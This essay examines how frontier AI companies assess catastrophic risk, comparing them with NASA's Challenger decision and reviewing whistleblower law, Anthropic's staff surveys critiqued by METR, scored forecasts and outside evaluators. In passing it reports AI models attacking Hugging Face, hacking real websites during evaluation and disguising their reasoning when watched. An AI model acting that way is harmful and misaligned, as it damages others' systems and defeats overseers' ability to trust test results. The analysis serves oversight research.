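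The biggest difference between NASA and the AI companies is in what their leaders believe about risk. The NASA managers who accepted the O-ring damage thought the risk was tiny, while Altman and Dario Amodei say in public that the risk from AI is serious. Feynman found that NASA's managers thought the risk was much lower than its engineers did. The reverse may be true at AI companies, if Samuel Marks is right that senior AI staff worry more than junior ones. That should make leaders more willing to listen to warnings. But an executive can agree that AI is dangerous and still reject a warning about a specific model, especially if he accepts the race argument. He may also think he already knows what he is being warned about. Employees who call such an executive out of touch may mean that he understands the general danger but doesn't know the latest test results.

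### Where the comparison with aerospace fails

The O-rings were not designed to burn, so engineers could photograph and measure any burning as a deviation from the specification. Developers don't specify most of what an AI model will do, so it is harder to say when one has deviated. Vaughan's cycle starts with a recognisable sign of danger, but people at an AI company may disagree about whether they have seen one.

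Feynman could also check the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure against earlier rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, which made the estimate look absurd. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so if an Anthropic engineer puts the risk at 20% and her manager puts it at 1%, past cases can't show whose estimate is more accurate.

A shuttle on the launch pad was fairly safe until ignition, so the engineers could ask for a delay until the weather warmed up. An AI model can do harm while the company is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Postponing the release therefore removes only some of the danger, and a warning that arrives just before release may already be late. A delay would also have set NASA back only a few days or, at worst, some months, whereas an AI company may believe that waiting lets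 a more reckless rival take the lead.

If the most advanced models disguise their reasoning when people are watching, as Mills's sources say, a clean test result is weaker evidence than a clean O-ring was, because an O-ring can't hide its damage from an inspector.

Investigators studied Challenger closely because it exploded. Nobody holds hearings about launches that went well despite engineers' objections, so the famous cases make dissenters look more reliable than they are. Suppose an AI company's staff raise 50 serious objections a year and two are right. A manager who overrules all 50 will be right 96% of the time, and will probably conclude from experience that her judgement is good.

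## What keeps internal risk assessment honest?

A company can misjudge a danger because employees who see it keep quiet, or because employees sincerely think there is nothing to report. Most safeguards that lawmakers and AI companies have adopted so far deal with the first problem. Outside checks and scored forecasts can help with the second and have better evidence behind them. However, companies either don't seem to use them or keep some control over how they work.

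### Making it safe to report

As a doctoral student at Harvard, Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight units in two hospitals, using a survey of nurses about their teams and trained investigators who looked for errors. The best-led units had the most recorded errors, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

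Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about mistakes, not more careless. A colleague who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results then observed the units and ranked them by how open they were. His ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Eight units is a tiny sample, but in a 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, she found that members of some teams shared a belief that they could admit errors and ask for help without being punished or embarrassed. She called this psychological safety. Teams with more of it learned more from their mistakes, and observers rated their work more highly.

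Her result makes low numbers of reported problems hard to interpret. If one team makes 100 errors and reports 20, and another makes 60 and reports 45, a manager who counts reports will reward the team that made more errors. The same applies to AI companies, and outsiders who punish the company that discloses most encourage the others to disclose less. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming but ended up with a moderately better opinion of the company, because it hadn't been obliged to reveal so much.

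No frontier company seems to publish a measure of psychological safety. Even a high score would not prove much about risk, because employees who feel free to object may still all agree, or their managers may do nothing about the objections.

Aviation has gone further and built a reporting system outside the employer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had an easy way to warn TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

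A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees a problem can report it to NASA. Analysts may call for details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter and send back a dated slip from the top of the form. If the FAA later pursues a pilot over the same event, she can show the slip to prove she reported it. Except in the case of accidents and crimes, the FAA won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has a clean record for the past five years, though it may still record a violation.

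The Aviation Safety Reporting System now gets around 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million, which is good evidence that people will report when it's safe and useful. It's weaker evidence that the reports prevented crashes, because cockpit warning systems, simulators and radar improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

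There seems to be no equivalent for staff at frontier AI companies, though recent events suggest one would be useful. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records. According to thezvi, it found 141,006 cases in which models under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, and three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found a hazard of its own because a rival had made one public, which is how the United report should have worked.

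The aviation system would need some changes to work for AI companies. Pilots mostly feared the regulator, so the regulator's promise not to punish them for reporting was valuable. An AI researcher is more likely to fear her employer, which can fire her and stop her shares from vesting, so the employer would have to make the promise. It would also be hard to hide which company a report came from when only a few have models that could cause the incident.

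### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written to protect AI company employees who report risks. It bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

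Under SB 53, "covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon probably would not have qualified because he worked on pretraining. He also warned the public instead of the attorney general, and his warning was about where the race was heading rather than a specific danger or violation. SB 53 offers little protection to someone in his position, although California's general labour law would still protect them if they reported a crime or another breach of law.

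The EU's whistleblower rules cover more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 they have protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The rules can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they take effect through member states' national laws, so they give little protection to a researcher whose employer is in San Francisco. They don't cover Google DeepMind's London staff either, since Britain has left the EU and has its own whistleblowing law.

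New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower protection. But the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection applies whether or not their job involves assessing risk, so on this point it is broader than SB 53's.

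The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would set a national standard. It would cover employees and contractors who report dangers from AI, even where no law has been broken, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to waive those protections. It doesn't appear to have passed as of early December 2026, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

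Evidence from other industries suggests that legal protection for whistleblowers is worth having but often fails. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their duties changed significantly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 partly to protect such employees, but in the Act's first three years fewer than 4% of those who complained of retaliation won at the first stage.

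Financial rewards seem to have done more than legal protection to get employees to report fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. None of the AI laws offers such a reward. It would be hard to design one for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there is no stolen money to recover and share.

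### The companies' own policies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. Three of the four indicators in its governance category are about whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated whistleblowers. Anthropic got a B for the category, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades don't measure whistleblowing alone, because the fourth indicator covers company structure and each reviewer chose their own weights.

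The reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable written policy but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In 2025 Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. An employee deciding whether to report something will probably pay more attention to that order than to the policy.

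A good reporting channel must also reach someone with the power to act. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether Google DeepMind had any body that could halt a release without executives' consent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve companies' safety policies, gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail.

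### Sixteen employees as evidence

Companies also use their employees' opinions as formal evidence about danger. For example, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". The reasoning was that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it was far from replacing the whole research staff.

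Automated tests had previously supported such claims, but they could no longer do so for Opus 4.6. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own) could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

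METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company arrived at that result. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question as asked, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

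The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, even though 40% is not very low.

The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all of them had immediately ticked the lowest box, up to 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed (at the 95% confidence level, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 5%).

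METR also thought the wording might lead people towards reassuring answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's rules would call for stronger safeguards, and the introduction said the results would help to decide whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools and the programmers' skill with them have improved since, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

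Contacting only the five could move the result in only one direction. If three people misread the question and answered too high, and three others misread it and answered too low, talking to only the first three would correct the high answers and leave the low ones in place. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only the company's summaries of the conversations.

Even so, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A risk assessment can therefore be correct even if the process behind it would have reached the same conclusion had the risk been higher.

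### What changed afterwards

In April 2026 Anthropic asked 18 employees about a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. This time the company published the raw answers without contacting any of the respondents, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it followed up with them.

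Publishing the dissenting answers was an improvement. Oddly, about the same share of staff gave high answers both times, five of 16 and then five of 18, even though the second model was far better. Perhaps the question mostly measured how people interpreted "drop-in replacement", or staff raised their standards as models improved.

The survey mattered less this time. Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model. The company admitted that it was hard to make the grounds for this judgement clear to outsiders. One well-informed person may well judge better than 18 survey respondents, but outsiders could at least criticise the survey.

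Anthropic also surveyed technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI, and the average answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that the effect on AI progress as a whole was less than a doubling, because research also depends on computing power. METR later suspected that the staff figures were too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that well-informed employees would put the real speed-up closer to 1.5 times. It still considers careful surveys of employees and managers one of the best measures available, so the objections to the 16-person survey don't rule out surveying staff.

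By September Anthropic had found a partial substitute for the survey. It reported no new survey for Claude Mythos 5.1 but gave results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a real fault that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Model 2, an internal model that it doesn't plan to release, had scored 62.8% on what appears to be the same test, according to thezvi. The 85% threshold is a staff judgement, but Anthropic published it before any model reached it, so everyone will be able to see if it changes.

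Day-to-day experience remained the most important evidence in assessing Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's confidence had fallen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made the same change to its risk estimate for automated research, partly because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished models from researchers and partly because it saw early signs of acceleration.

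### A survey that could change a decision

METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording, and either add an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let people write any percentage. It also recommended reporting how long each person had used the model. A larger sample should be easy to get, since over a thousand employees answered the company's August poll on AI's future.

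Further changes would make the answers harder to distort. One is real anonymity, which a survey of 16 people can hardly offer because a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. The company should also decide on the wording, and on what result would count as a warning, before anyone sees an answer. Otherwise the standard can shift under pressure, as it did the night before the Challenger launch.

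An outside body should run the survey. It could then contact people who gave low answers as well as high ones, and pass on what they meant without saying who they were. The company should also publish the dissenters' reasons, not just count them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that wasn't involved in the original decision reviews it, and the employee can ask for the file to be made public. If the person who thought Mythos Preview could already replace a researcher had written a page explaining why, readers could have judged whether she had misunderstood the question or noticed something the other 17 had missed.

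### Forecasts that somebody can score

Scoring forecasts penalises people for being wrong, whereas a survey only records what they believe. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, while a colleague who gave it 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

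The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. If an employee believes that an event has probability p, and she reports f, she should expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when she reports the probability she believes. For example, someone who believes there is a 30% chance that a model will escape its test environment this quarter expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 10% to please her manager.

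Forecasters need to answer many questions before their scores mean much. Suppose four of 20 possible incidents happen. An employee who gave each a 20% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.16, and one who gave each 5% gets about 0.18, where lower is better. If only two had happened, the second employee would have scored better. A frontier company could easily generate enough questions, such as whether outsiders will break a new safeguard within a month of release, whether a model will pass a particular test, or whether monitors will catch a planted attempt at sabotage.

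Decent experimental evidence shows that people can improve at forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on world events, in which Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over a control group in each of the four years. But the experiment tested training, and the volunteers had nothing at stake in the answers. Google's staff had play money at stake in their prediction markets and still leaned towards outcomes that were good for Google. Scoring forecasts doesn't remove such a bias, but it lets a company see the bias and correct for it.

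This scoring method doesn't work for extinction. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance gets a nearly perfect score of 0.000001, while someone who gave it 10% gets a worse score of 0.01, even if 10% was the right estimate. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be there to calculate the scores, so any scores that are calculated will favour the people who gave the lowest probabilities.

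The 2022 tournament suggests that the best short-run forecasters may not be the best judges of extinction risk. Short-run track records are more realistically used to check narrower claims. If a team keeps giving a 5% chance to safeguard failures that happen 20% of the time, its managers should distrust its next assurance about safeguards.

No frontier company seems to publish scored forecasts by its own staff. One reason may be legal risk, since the forecasts would show what the company knew before an accident. Employees could influence some outcomes, for instance by making a test easier to pass, so someone other than the forecasters should decide how each question turned out.

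### Outside eyes

A company can let other people review its risk assessments instead of asking its employees for better judgements. Anthropic started trying this in 2025. It published its report on the risks from Claude Opus 4 with reviews by METR and by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find faults in the company's safety arguments (Anthropic, 2025). The reviewers and the company's technical staff saw the passages that the public couldn't, so several people could object if Anthropic had removed something merely because it was embarrassing.

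METR has also published two versions of its review of a report on sabotage risks. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommended that people read the first version. Without the first version, a company could fix each mistake the reviewer finds, and readers would never know there had been any.

These early reviews depended on the company's goodwill. When METR examined the February risk report, Anthropic could demand redactions or veto the whole review. It used neither power, but METR knew about the veto while writing. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared, but they wouldn't have learned its findings.

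The review was also slow. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May, a month after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, which the review didn't apply to.

A reviewer can also miss problems outside the scope of its review. The February report listed who could use Anthropic's stronger models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons: a life sciences company, cleared government users and "a few hundred" others. In August the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate models' answers. About 50,000 people had used those platforms for some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Presumably nobody working on the February report knew about this, since the company later volunteered the information.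 METR hadn't reviewed the sections on biological weapons, so it had no occasion to notice the omission.

Outside evaluators got much better access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might go rogue. METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

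OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay might be reasonable while OpenAI fixes a security hole an assessor has found, but if the assessor finds that a model due for release next week is unsafe, a month's delay would make the warning too late to affect the release. Having four assessors makes it more likely that one of them will spot a problem, though a danger could still fall outside all of their agreed scopes.

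The best evidence on outside checks comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that were required to have their pollution audited. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a randomised trial with 473 of these plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). In the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

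AI companies have adopted only some of this. They choose their own assessors and can presumably stop inviting them. METR doesn't take payment from the companies for its evaluations, which removes one of the problems the Gujarat reform fixed, but it still needs the companies to give it access. thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold the company to its mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't.

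Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they often failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported that they had been too deferential to the banks and too slow to speak up. People who share an office with the staff they assess may adopt their assumptions, as Hugh Gusterson did at Livermore. Regulators try to limit this by moving examiners to a different bank every few years. METR could rotate its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI, now that both companies let it in.

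### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

Ranked by how well researchers have shown that they work somewhere, the safeguards come out roughly as follows:

| Safeguard | Best evidence | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors whom the company neither picks nor pays | Randomised trial in Gujarat | What the company can claim, and staff beliefs if staff read the findings |
| Scored forecasts | Randomised trials of forecasting training | Beliefs about near-term events |
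| Confidential reporting to a third party | Fifty years of heavy use in aviation, but no controlled test | Speech, and the beliefs of people who learn from the reports |
| Psychological safety | Correlations in hospitals and companies | Mostly speech |
| Legal protection | Frequent retaliation despite the law | Speech only |
| Staff surveys as proof of safety | One well-documented case, which METR found inadequate | Neither, though anonymity makes answers franker |

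The first row describes the Gujarat system, not what AI companies have now. Assessors who depend on a company's invitation probably belong nearer the middle. Legal protection also deserves a slightly higher place, because a law may deter retaliation in cases researchers never hear about, and the other speech safeguards work better when staff know the law protects them.

Protecting employees who speak up can't help when nobody has a doubt to voice. The mortgage managers who bought second homes before the 2007 crash had no concerns to report, so a hotline or whistleblower law would have made no difference to them. If shares and the race argument mostly affect what AI staff sincerely believe, as seems likely, much of the effort now going into reporting channels won't help either. But a company would still need some protection for speech before it could measure what its staff believe, because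 a frightened employee won't give an honest forecast if her manager can see it.

METR's embedded assessors could survey Anthropic's employees with little extra effort, since the assessors already have access to staff there, and they answer to a different organization. Every month, they could ask a few hundred employees the same anonymous questions, including how likely each of a dozen incidents is to happen before the next quarter. They could then publish the scores, along with the reasons given by anyone who disagreed.
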